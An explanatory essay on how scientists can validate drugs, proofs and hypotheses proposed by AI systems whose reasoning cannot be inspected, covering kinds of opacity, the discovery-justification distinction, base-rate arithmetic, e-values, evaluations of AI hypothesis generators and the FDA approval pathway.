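# Validating scientific claims made by AI when its reasoning cannot be inspected

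## When an AI's reasons for a claim cannot be inspected

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose drugs, materials, hypotheses and mathematical proofs, and scientists have to decide which of these proposals to believe. They ordinarily judge a new claim partly by testing it and partly by weighing its rationale, meaning the author's reasons for proposing it, as distinct from evidence found later. With many AI systems, the rationale is unavailable because people cannot inspect or follow how the model arrived at its output, a state known as opacity. Scientists then have to validate the claim by other means, such as statistics, laboratory work, clinical trials, expert review or formal proof. Each of these can partly substitute for a rationale, some much more than others.

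A recent search for antibiotics is a typical case. The bacterium that causes gonorrhoea has become resistant to one drug after another, and in June 2026 James Collins's group at MIT and Harvard published two new compounds that work against resistant strains. Boettner describes the search in *Machine-learning how to overcome antibiotic-resistant gonorrhea*. The group tested 38,650 small molecules on the bacterium and recorded which ones slowed its growth. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to screen about 6 million compounds, which gave them 213 candidates (a candidate is a molecule, material, hypothesis or method proposed for testing). Laboratory assays for potency, resistance and toxicity then narrowed these to two leads, A1 and MP20.

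The network predicted antibacterial activity from chemical structure alone. Foster explains in *AI helps uncover new antibiotic candidates against drug-resistant gonorrhea* that the group deliberately trained it on whether molecules stopped growth, without specifying any part of the bacterium for them to attack. So when the network ranked A1 highly, it gave a score but no reason. Scientists at Karolinska Institutet later used a protein-profiling method to show that A1 targets alanine racemase, an enzyme the bacterium needs to build its cell wall, according to the institute's *AI helps identify new antibiotic candidates against drug resistant gonorrhoea* (2026). MP20 seems to make the bacterial membrane leakier, but nobody has yet identified the mechanism.

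Finding A1's target explained why the compound works, but why the network picked it is still as obscure as it was on the day of the screen.

### Three kinds of opacity

In the antibiotic case, people can see the model's computation but cannot interpret it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone with access to a neural network can read all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but cannot translate them into statements about molecules or earthquakes. In a simple linear regression, each coefficient shows how much a named quantity counts. The individual weights of a deep network do not correspond to named quantities in this way. Duede uses two terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel to describe what is missing. A model has algorithmic transparency if people can state the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs, and structural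 transparency if they can see how its parts carry out those rules. Deep networks lack both, because the rules emerge in training and no programmer writes them down.

Language models raise a different difficulty. They can fluently explain why they proposed a hypothesis, but the explanation may not describe the process that produced the hypothesis. Often outsiders do not get even an explanation. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the results came with the prompts behind them. The same ten came with what OpenAI called "reasoning traces", but these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts, and the account they summarized might itself be inaccurate.

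An argument can also be opaque when every step is visible. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is about 60,000 pages long and close to unreadable. Alpöge has said that most of that length is probably unnecessary. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts proofs that editing could not make readable, "not merely unread but unreadable", because they would be too complex for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

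Limited quantitative evidence supports the worry about alien style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) measured how far back proofs reach for the propositions they cite, and found an average distance of 111.2 for AI proofs and 86.3 for human ones. The paper predicts that this will make AI proofs harder to read, which is plausible, but the distances alone do not show it. The problem could also arise outside mathematics. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a hypothetical technology or scientific object that people can test and use without having the concepts to understand why it works.

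These kinds of opacity cause different problems. A long proof that a machine has checked can be fully justified, but people mainly lose the ability to learn from it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them to do new things. A bare score from a network is only as informative as the network's past record. A stated reason that is false can be worse than none because it encourages unsupported confidence.

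### Discovery and justification

Whether a scientist should worry that an AI's rationale cannot be inspected depends on what the rationale is for. Philosophers of science have long distinguished discovery, how someone reached an idea, from justification, how people show that the idea is true. They usually trace the distinction to Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938 and to Karl Popper. The stock example is August Kekulé, the nineteenth-century chemist who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him after he dreamt of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring, and chemists settled the matter by experiment.

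Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, connects this with the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. He cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for rejecting a hypothesis because a Jewish scientist had proposed it. Mizrahi concludes from the distinction that scientists may use opaque models to come up with ideas but should not use them to test those ideas.

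Duede reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how scientists already work. He argues that opacity does harm when people treat a network's output as a finding, because a finding needs reasons and the network's reasons cannot be inspected, but that it does little harm when the output only directs attention. In rough outline, researchers suppose that some unknown function connects two sets of phenomena, build a dataset to represent that connection, and train a network on it. If the network predicts well, there is probably something to find, so they study its behaviour, form their own conjecture, and justify it without relying on the network.

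Duede's first example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, properties that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and a team including researchers at DeepMind wanted to know whether the two were connected. They trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, and the network was right about 78% of the time. By measuring how sensitive its error was to each input, the team found that three quantities did most of the work. From these the mathematicians defined a new property, the "natural slope" of a knot, and conjectured a relation between slope and signature. They built awkward cases that broke the conjecture, repaired it, and finally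 proved that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, vol the knot's volume and inj its injectivity radius, another geometric measure. The proof makes no mention of the network. Had the network been a coin that happened to land well, the theorem would be just as true.

The other example concerns predicting where aftershocks strike. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, while a neural network trained on past earthquakes reached 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen place that had an aftershock above a randomly chosen place that did not, so guessing scores 0.5.) Seismologists took this as a sign that the theory was missing something, and compared the network's maps of risk with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including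 the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, even though none of them was among its inputs or outputs.

The knot case supports Duede's argument about as well as any case could, because the proof can be checked without relying on the network. The aftershock case gives weaker support. The researchers chose the three quantities because they agreed with the network, so if the network had picked up some quirk of the earthquake records, the improved theory could reflect it too. Duede answers that the new theory can be justified without the network, since it fits first principles and predicts better than the old one. That seems right provided that geophysicists test the theory on earthquakes that weren't used in training, because its justification is separate from its discovery only to the extent that the test is independent.

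The antibiotic search fits the pattern too. People believe that A1 kills the bacterium because it stopped growth in the laboratory and lowered the infection in mice, not because a network gave it a high score.

### When people rely on outputs they have not tested

Duede concedes that the argument does not cover some uses, such as predicting protein structures. This is a large exception. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted some 200 million structures, far more than laboratories could ever check, and researchers use them every day as if they were more or less correct.

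In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists choose which ideas to pursue based on the track record of whatever generates them and on theoretical reasons to expect it to work. Rathkopf notes that AlphaFold's developers had given reasons, before any large-scale validation, to think that its structures would be biologically plausible, so it did not win funding merely for producing intriguing guesses.

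The deeper part of the reply rests on reliabilism, the view that a true belief amounts to knowledge when a reliable process produced it. On this view, anything that makes the process more reliable directly affects what people may believe, even if it only removes errors. AlphaFold 3 shows how this can work while the network stays opaque. Its generating component sometimes invents neat, compact structure in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, so the developers have it produce many versions of each structure. A separate component, trained to predict errors, helps to rank the versions. The ranking also penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures that leave more of the protein exposed, as shapeless stretches usually are. The user receives the top-ranked version with a confidence score for each small region. The developers checked on proteins outside the training set that low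 scores pick out the shapeless stretches. Rathkopf holds that the whole workflow around the generator is what deserves trust, since nobody reads the generator's reasoning at any stage.

Duede probably doesn't need to deny the history, since Duede already accepts that a good record is enough to make an idea worth pursuing. Duede and Rathkopf really disagree about outputs that people act on before any test, and there Rathkopf has the better case. For example, anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting, but by then it is no longer useful as a forecast.

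Rathkopf acknowledges that this reply is limited, because people can build such filters only where they already know a lot about the subject. The developers of AlphaFold 3 could catch invented structure because biologists already understood how shapeless stretches of protein behave. Even then, some errors get through. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a comparison of AlphaFold 3 with 74 experimental structures from one family of receptors. The model captured the overall shape of the receptors well but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them, whose placement matters most to drug designers. In a field that nobody understands well, it may be impossible to build a filter at all.

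### Why people accept opaque reasoning from one another

Mo argues that social checks let scientists rely on each other's work even though human reasoning is opaque too. Many scientists cannot say where their best ideas came from, but people who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions and press on weak points. An AI agent has no career to lose, nobody can sanction it, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached its result. Mo concludes that science needs a technical substitute for these checks, namely workflows that automatically record what an agent did.

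These mechanisms are real, but they explain less than Mo claims. Mo's paper opens with a 2015 finding that only 36% of psychology studies held up with statistically significant results when other researchers repeated them. Every one of those studies had authors with reputations, whom colleagues could question and universities could dismiss. The figure might have been even lower without accountability, but most results failed a second test even though the researchers were accountable and could explain their work.

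The knot theorem, which Mo also discusses, supports the same point. Mo grants that the network's opacity was irrelevant there because mathematicians had a proof, so they could rely on checking it instead of on reputation or questioning. People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt as saying that "biology is working with black boxes all the time". Doctors, for example, prescribe familiar painkillers although scientists do not understand every step of how they act. Since a molecule has no reputation and cannot be questioned, people rely on the record of trials and on knowing that a company and a regulator will answer for mistakes.

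Some mathematicians and computer scientists would side with Mo. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem comes to count as true only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and absorbed it into their work. This describes well how mathematicians come to understand a result, but it has become harder to defend as an account of how they come to accept that the result is correct. The organisations that confirmed the Riemann proof declared full confidence within a day, long before anyone could have read 60,000 pages.

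An AI is also somewhat more accountable than the comparison suggests. Its developer and the scientist who signs the paper both have reputations to protect, and Mo recommends that a named person answer for each AI contribution. People can also ask a model the same question a thousand times in slightly different forms, which would be impractical with a human colleague.

Mo's argument is most persuasive where scientists rely on testimony. When a researcher writes that she discarded two samples because they were contaminated, readers mostly take her word for it, since they have no easy way to check. They can trust her largely because she can be questioned and penalized. An agent that tries thousands of configurations overnight makes many such choices, and a complete log would let others check them. So the gap between human and AI opacity seems wide for claims that depend on somebody's word, and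 narrow or absent where a proof or a decisive experiment is available. A log records what the agent did, but the agent's reasons may remain as obscure as before.

### What a rationale gives a validator

A rationale can help a validator, the person who has to test the claim, even if the claim can be well supported without it. One benefit is a higher starting probability. Suppose a chemist had proposed A1 by reasoning that the bacterium cannot build its wall without alanine racemase, that this molecule should block that enzyme, and that it should therefore kill the bacterium. Other chemists could check each step separately before testing A1 in infected mice. If the steps held, A1 would enter its trials with better odds than an arbitrary compound and would need less evidence to reach the same level of confidence. Counting the rationale in A1's favor does not commit the genetic fallacy. Mizrahi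 allows that facts about an idea's origin can count if people assess them as part of its justification, and a chain of testable steps passes that assessment, unlike a dream. A rationale that nobody has checked does not improve the odds, even if it is fluent enough to make readers more confident.

A rationale also indicates where a claim should hold. In the People's Daily Online article, the structural biologist Daniela Rhodes points out that researchers have historically tested many drugs mainly on men within a narrow age range. If doctors know how a drug works, they can ask whether the step it acts on differs in women or older patients. If they don't, the trial's result covers the kind of people who took part, and extending it to anyone else is a guess until someone runs another trial. Similarly, Rathkopf observes that a weather model's past accuracy is a reason to trust its forecast only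 if future conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter, and identifying those ways requires knowledge of the atmosphere.

Finally, knowing the rationale for a claim can help scientists predict where it will fail. Rathkopf discusses the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's objection that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it goes wrong, which is rarely possible with deep networks. Melis Anahtar, who led the antibiotic study with two colleagues, told Foster that one or two mutations can be enough to stop a drug from binding to its target. Since A1 binds to alanine racemase, microbiologists know to look first for mutations in the gene for that enzyme. Resistance to MP20 appeared rarely in laboratory tests, but microbiologists do not yet know which mutations to watch for in patients.

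## How much evidence a claim needs when it comes without a reason

A claim needs more evidence when it has no checked rationale to raise its starting probability. The extra amount can be calculated with simple arithmetic. It is often about one more test, but only under conditions that AI-generated claims may not meet.

### From base rate to positive predictive value

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 candidates and 1% of them work (the base rate). A laboratory tests each candidate once. The test has 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of the candidates that work, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of the candidates that don't work pass by chance. On average, 8 of the 10 working candidates pass, along with 49.5 of the 990 others. So about 14% of the candidates that pass (8 of 57.5) work. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

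People often expect something closer to 95%, because the threshold was 5%. But the threshold is the chance that a worthless candidate passes, which is different from the chance that a passing candidate is worthless. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, 1 − β the power and α the false-positive rate, then

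PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A good candidate is 16 times as likely to pass as a worthless one (80% divided by 5%). This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and each pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 16. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 16 to 99, which is again a 14% probability.

| Procedure | Good candidates that pass | Worthless candidates that pass | Share of passes that are true | Tests per good candidate found |
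|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a 5% threshold | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 125 |
| A second independent test of everything that passed | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 165 |
| One test at a 0.5% threshold | 8 | 5 | 62% | 125, each larger |
| One test at 5%, with a rationale that lifts the base rate to 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 12.5 |

The rationale multiplies the starting odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. One more ordinary test would multiply them by slightly more, so a laboratory can match the rationale by testing again or by setting a stricter threshold. To keep 80% power at the 0.5% threshold, a typical two-sided test needs about 70% more observations on every candidate. Retesting takes fewer observations, because only 57 or 58 candidates need it, but it loses some of the good ones. The tradition of asking for two trials before approving a drug also relies on multiplying the odds.

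Tenfold is a generous estimate of how much a rationale raises the base rate. Drug development provides a measured example, because human genetics sometimes gives researchers a reason to expect that acting on a particular protein will affect a disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from the first phase of clinical trials to the market. About 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. If genetic support raised that to 26%, it would multiply the odds of approval by roughly 3, far less than the factor of 16 from one ordinary test. The advantage grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene but hardly depended on how strongly the gene affected the disease.

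Most of this genetic support was found after developers had chosen the target, so it usually wasn't their reason for choosing it, but it still distinguished successes from failures. A validator can therefore look for such support when an opaque model proposes a drug target, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Ioannidis used the formula to argue that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but found the argument partly circular. They argued that Ioannidis's model weakens the evidence from every study so much that hardly any could overcome a low starting probability. The worked example is similarly limited because it treats all passes alike. A result that chance would produce once in a million trials is much stronger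 evidence than one that barely crosses the 5% line, so a validator who knows the actual result should use it.

### When more testing does not make up the difference

The table assumes that worthless candidates pass only by luck. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the share of would-be failures that researchers report as successes because of flexible or selective analysis. If this share is 10%, one test at the 5% threshold passes 8.2 good candidates and about 144 worthless ones, and the positive predictive value falls from 14% to 5%. At the stricter threshold it falls from 62% to 7%, because nearly all the false passes there come from bias, which a stricter threshold doesn't reduce.

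A second test helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests draw on the same flawed dataset, most worthless candidates that pass the first will also pass the second. Studies that rely on the same AI model may also share errors. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which such errors never averaged out.

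The number of attempts behind the successes also matters. In the worked example, two passes in two attempts give a 72% chance that the claim is true. If ten laboratories test each candidate and at least two report a pass, the chance is only about 10%, because nearly 9% of worthless candidates would pass at least twice in ten tries. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated that when at least three of ten studies with 80% power succeed, a claim is 90% likely to be true if its starting odds were 1 to 10, but 0.9% likely if they were 1 to 10,000. They also warn that replication works this way only if researchers report their failures.

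The other obstacle is the number of tests required. Without a rationale, the laboratory in the example runs 125 tests for every good candidate it finds, compared with 12.5 with a rationale. This is feasible for growth assays on bacteria but not for clinical trials, which take years and expose patients to risk, so developers have to raise the base rate by easier methods first. A rationale can raise it, and so can a score from a network with a good past record, as in the antibiotic search. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that verification is a growing bottleneck, because AI systems produce hypotheses in bulk while experts still verify most of them slowly and by hand.

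### Choosing the best of many

An AI system can generate and score a huge number of candidates and report only the winner, which can make a worthless candidate look impressive even when each test is sound. If the scores of 100 worthless candidates differ only through random noise that follows a bell curve, the best will score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean. A single worthless candidate named in advance would score that high only 0.6% of the time. The best of 1,000 would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million would average 4.9.

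The simplest remedy is to retest the winning candidate on fresh data, where its expected score is back at the mean. Alternatively, researchers can divide the significance threshold by the number of candidates, a method called the Bonferroni correction. They need to know that number, so without a complete log of an agent's attempts, nobody can tell how much to discount the one it reports.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, extend this reasoning to generative AI. They argue that a convincing result is evidence only if false results rarely look convincing, and developers train generative models to produce output that people find plausible. In their illustration, a model produces something convincing one time in 50 even when there is nothing to find, but an observer who sees one convincing output among a million conceivable ones takes the chance of a coincidence to be one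 in a million. If a researcher picks the best of 20 independent attempts, the chance of a convincing falsehood rises to about 33%. With 90% power, the likelihood ratio is then only 2.7. At the 1% base rate of the worked example, the claim would be less than 3% likely to be true.

One example comes from neuroscience, where some systems reconstruct what a person was looking at from a brain scan. A realistic picture is almost no evidence that the reconstruction worked, because the image generator makes realistic pictures whatever the scan contains. If the reconstruction lets someone pick the true image out of 100 similar ones, that is much better evidence, because a spurious reconstruction would do so only about 1% of the time. Even this test fails if it uses the same measure of similarity that the system was built to optimize, or if the answers have leaked into the training data, which correcting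 for the number of attempts doesn't fix.

Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend negative controls. Researchers run the whole procedure, including the step where they choose the best result, on material where they know the effect is absent. They then count how often the procedure still produces a convincing result, which measures the false-positive rate directly. This requires no access to the model's reasoning, so it works equally well for opaque systems.

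### Adding up evidence with e-values

Researchers who test a claim repeatedly may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. They usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis of no effect is true. A researcher who checks the p-value after every batch of data and stops the first time it drops below 0.05 will report an effect in far more than 5% of cases where none exists.

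Statisticians developed e-values partly to solve this problem. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain them as bets. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair or worse if it were true. The e-value is the number of dollars the sceptic ends up with. If the null hypothesis is true, the average is at most one dollar. The chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would be higher, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate.

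The sceptic can then stake everything on the next experiment. As long as each bet is fair given all the earlier results, the e-values multiply, so a 4 followed by a 5 makes 20. If there is no effect, the running product of the e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) applies this theorem to the approval of new products. Researchers may therefore check the running product after each test and decide whether to stop or continue. Multiplying is not safe when several analyses use the same data, so Vovk and Wang average the e-values instead, which gives 4.5 for the 4 and the 5.

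Researchers can turn a p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κp^(κ−1)

where they choose κ in advance between 0 and 1. With κ at one half, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. This is a steep price for the freedom to stop at will. Other kinds of e-value can be more efficient, but they require assumptions about how the data arose.

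Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used the conversion formula in POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests hypotheses stated in ordinary English. One agent identifies a measurable implication of the hypothesis and designs a test of it. This agent has access to the names of the tables and columns in a database but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on the result. A relevance checker discards tests that have little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the code for each remaining test, and the system multiplies the running total by the resulting e-value.

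Huang and colleagues set the error rate at 10%, so the total had to reach 10. One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A test of protein interactions found nothing and halved the total from 1 to 0.5. A correlation with related genes across tissues (p = 0.0088) raised it to 2.67. The next test did not produce a result. A test of rare genetic variants (p = 0.00047) then brought the total to 30.78, which implies that the test without a result had halved the total again.

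They measured the false-positive rate by shuffling the columns of each dataset to remove any real relationship, then counting how often POPPER still declared support. It did so 10.3% of the time on a benchmark covering six fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% of the time on two sets of hypotheses about genes. It detected 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Ronald Fisher's older method of combining p-values gave false-positive rates of 17% to 31%. Without the relevance checker, the rate reached 34% on one of the gene sets because irrelevant findings counted as support. With Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate reached 78%. Nine computational biologists performed about as well as POPPER on the same kind of task and took almost ten times as long, although nine people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

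On the set with the 8.2% false-positive rate, POPPER detected 58% of the true hypotheses, so a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about 7. If only 1% of the hypotheses were true to begin with, about 7% of those that passed would be true. Even with a controlled error rate, most hypotheses that pass will be false unless a reasonable share of those tested are true.

Shuffled data are also a fairly easy test, because shuffling destroys the misleading correlations that often accompany false hypotheses in real data, such as a correlation between two genes that are active in the same tissue for unrelated reasons. The guarantee also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. That is doubtful for well-known public databases, because a language model was probably trained on papers describing their contents. And the agents make ordinary mistakes. Misinterpreting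 a p-value was the most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues examined, at 36%.

POPPER controls errors for one hypothesis at a time, but someone with 1,000 candidates will care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. E-values can also control this rate, through a procedure called eBH. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on eBH to audit the behaviour of AI models. At a 5% false discovery rate, eBH accepts ten candidates out of 1,000 only if each of the ten has an e-value of at least 2,000.

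### Prediction and accommodation

POPPER's designers hid the data from the agent that plans the tests, a precaution that reflects an old philosophical dispute about prediction and accommodation. A theory predicts a result if nobody had verified the result when the theorist constructed the theory, and accommodates it if somebody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn among its supporters, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among its opponents.

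In *State of the field*, Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus discuss a scientist who fits a theory to existing data and then pretends to have predicted them. Most people would object to this. She seems to be claiming more support than she has, which makes sense only if fitting a theory to existing data provides less support than predicting them. This counts against the argument that predictivism is wrong because the theory and the data are the same whichever came first.

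Selection explains much of the difference. A theorist with enough freedom can find a formula to fit almost any data, just as a search through 100 worthless candidates will turn up a high score. John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order in time doesn't matter in itself. He has proposed that support depends on whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory. For example, astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. Physicists still regard this as strong support for the theory, because it had no quantity that Einstein could have adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit.

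Physicists can make that judgement because they can read the theory. With an opaque model, people usually cannot tell whether the data it explains also shaped its weights. So even if Worrall is right that timing has no importance of its own, it may be the best available sign that the model did not use the data. Prospective tests are especially valuable for AI because they use data that did not exist, or that researchers withheld, when the model made its claim. Researchers can run these tests without knowing the model's rationale, but they need a complete record of its predictions, because a developer could file 100 predictions and later publish only the five that came true.

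### How often AI-generated hypotheses are true

All of these calculations require a base rate, and researchers have only recently begun to measure one for AI-generated hypotheses. According to *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), researchers regard generating plausible hypotheses as largely solved, but working out which ones are correct remains hard.

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a test that approximates a prospective one. It uses relations between genes, diseases and chemicals that appeared in several papers from 2024 onwards but not in the earlier literature, along with pairs that have no known relation. Models trained on older material had to choose, for instance, whether a chemical raises a gene's activity, lowers it or has no relation to it. On 2,024 three-option questions, GPT-4o was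 right 62% of the time from memory and 67% when it could also consult older papers and a database of known relations. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 43% of the time from memory, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

These figures are not base rates for an open search. Two thirds of the pairs in TruthHypo had a real relation, whereas a model looking for new drug targets has to find the few real relations among a vast number of possible ones.

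TruthHypo also gives some evidence on how much a stated rationale should raise confidence in a claim. Xiong and colleagues broke each model's explanation into separate claims and checked whether earlier papers or the database supported them. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall, and 73% of the time when more than 80% of its claims had support. That level of support multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.7, which is much less than a single ordinary test would. The check concerns only whether the stated reasons are true, so it can work even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

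Systems that analyse data themselves produce a different mix of claims. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) evaluated their own system of that name, which spends up to 12 hours on a dataset, writing code and reading papers. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They confirmed 79% overall, including 86% of those from data analysis and 82% of those from the literature. They confirmed only 58% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation, which come closest to new hypotheses. The counts imply that there were only 19 interpretations, so the true rate for them could be quite different.

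Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing them with random alternatives. The first was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation, but 76% of random five-gene sets did at least as well. The second was a 12-gene signature for the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients better than 98% of random signatures, but 37% of random signatures showed an effect on risk at least as large. The third concerned two genes in breast cancer cells. One did no better than many random genes, while the other, CDO1, predicted part of the response to radiation better than 99.6% of them. Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one uncertain result and one failure.

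Even the successful test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it used the same dataset that Kosmos had analysed. Among 10,000 genes, 0.4% is about 40 genes. If Kosmos arrived at CDO1 by searching for strong correlations, it would have found one about this strong whether or not CDO1 matters. Testing the claim in new cell lines would settle the question.

In the largest study so far, Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had derived from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. The ratings included the probability that each hypothesis was true, but nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists gave higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own, which could reflect either expertise or partiality. When AI models rated the same hypotheses, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models were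 also less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect. This probably lowers the base rate of true hypotheses among the models' proposals, since in most fields most possible relationships don't exist.

Measurements of this kind go out of date quickly, as recent results in mathematics show. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI screening of 700 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts concluded that the AI had dealt with 13 of them, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. In September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that an AI system had solved some of 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's 372 papers followed a month later. The rate at which a model solves problems differs from the share of its claims that are true,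 but these results suggest that a 2024 model's record can reveal little about a current one. Someone who took TruthHypo's 62% as the base rate for a new system would probably underestimate both the model and how much harder an open search is than a three-way choice.

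## How a drug candidate is approved without a known rationale

Drug regulators are used to seeing most candidates fail, and to drugs that work in ways nobody can fully explain. They therefore rely on a series of tests that a drug can pass whether or not anyone knows why its developer chose it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results are good enough for a company to sell the drug.

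A drug's rationale is different from its mechanism of action, which is how the drug works in the body, and people can know one without the other. For example, the antibiotic A1 came from an opaque network, but biologists later found the enzyme it targets. The FDA asks very little about a drug's rationale at any stage, but a known mechanism can reduce the evidence the agency requires.

### From the laboratory to approval

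A developer first tests a candidate in cells and animals, mainly to see whether it has the intended effect and which doses are toxic. The developer then applies to the FDA to test the drug in people. US regulations require this application to describe the drug's mechanism in animals, if known, and to give a brief rationale for the drug or the study. A developer whose candidate came from an opaque model can use laboratory results as the rationale, for instance that the compound reduced an infection in mice. The FDA then has 30 days to object. It can block a first trial if the risk to participants is unreasonable or if it has too little information to judge that risk, but not because of how the developer found the drug.

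| Stage | Usual size | What the developer has to find out | What the developer has to say about choosing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | No human participants | Whether the drug has the intended effect, and which doses are toxic | A brief rationale, which can rest on test results |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | Side effects at rising doses, and how the body absorbs and removes the drug | Nothing beyond the case for running the trial |
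| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs that the drug works, and which dose to use | Nothing beyond the case for running the trial |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the drug works, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms | Nothing beyond the case for running the trial |
| FDA review | No new participants | Whether all the evidence together supports approval | Nothing |

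Researchers can test a drug in a trial without knowing why it might work, because they assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. The groups therefore differ only by chance in age, disease severity and everything else. If neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, their expectations cannot favour one group. A difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is then probably due to the drug, regardless of who or what proposed it.

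This reasoning fails if something biases the comparison during the trial. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives the example of a drug whose noticeable effects reveal who is taking it. If the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, patients who know they are on the drug may try harder. A high dropout rate can also ruin a trial, because patients who leave may differ from those who stay.

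Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Knowing how a drug works gives doctors some idea which injuries to watch for after approval. Without that knowledge, they depend more on noticing patterns in reports from patients.

### Why regulators leave AI discovery alone

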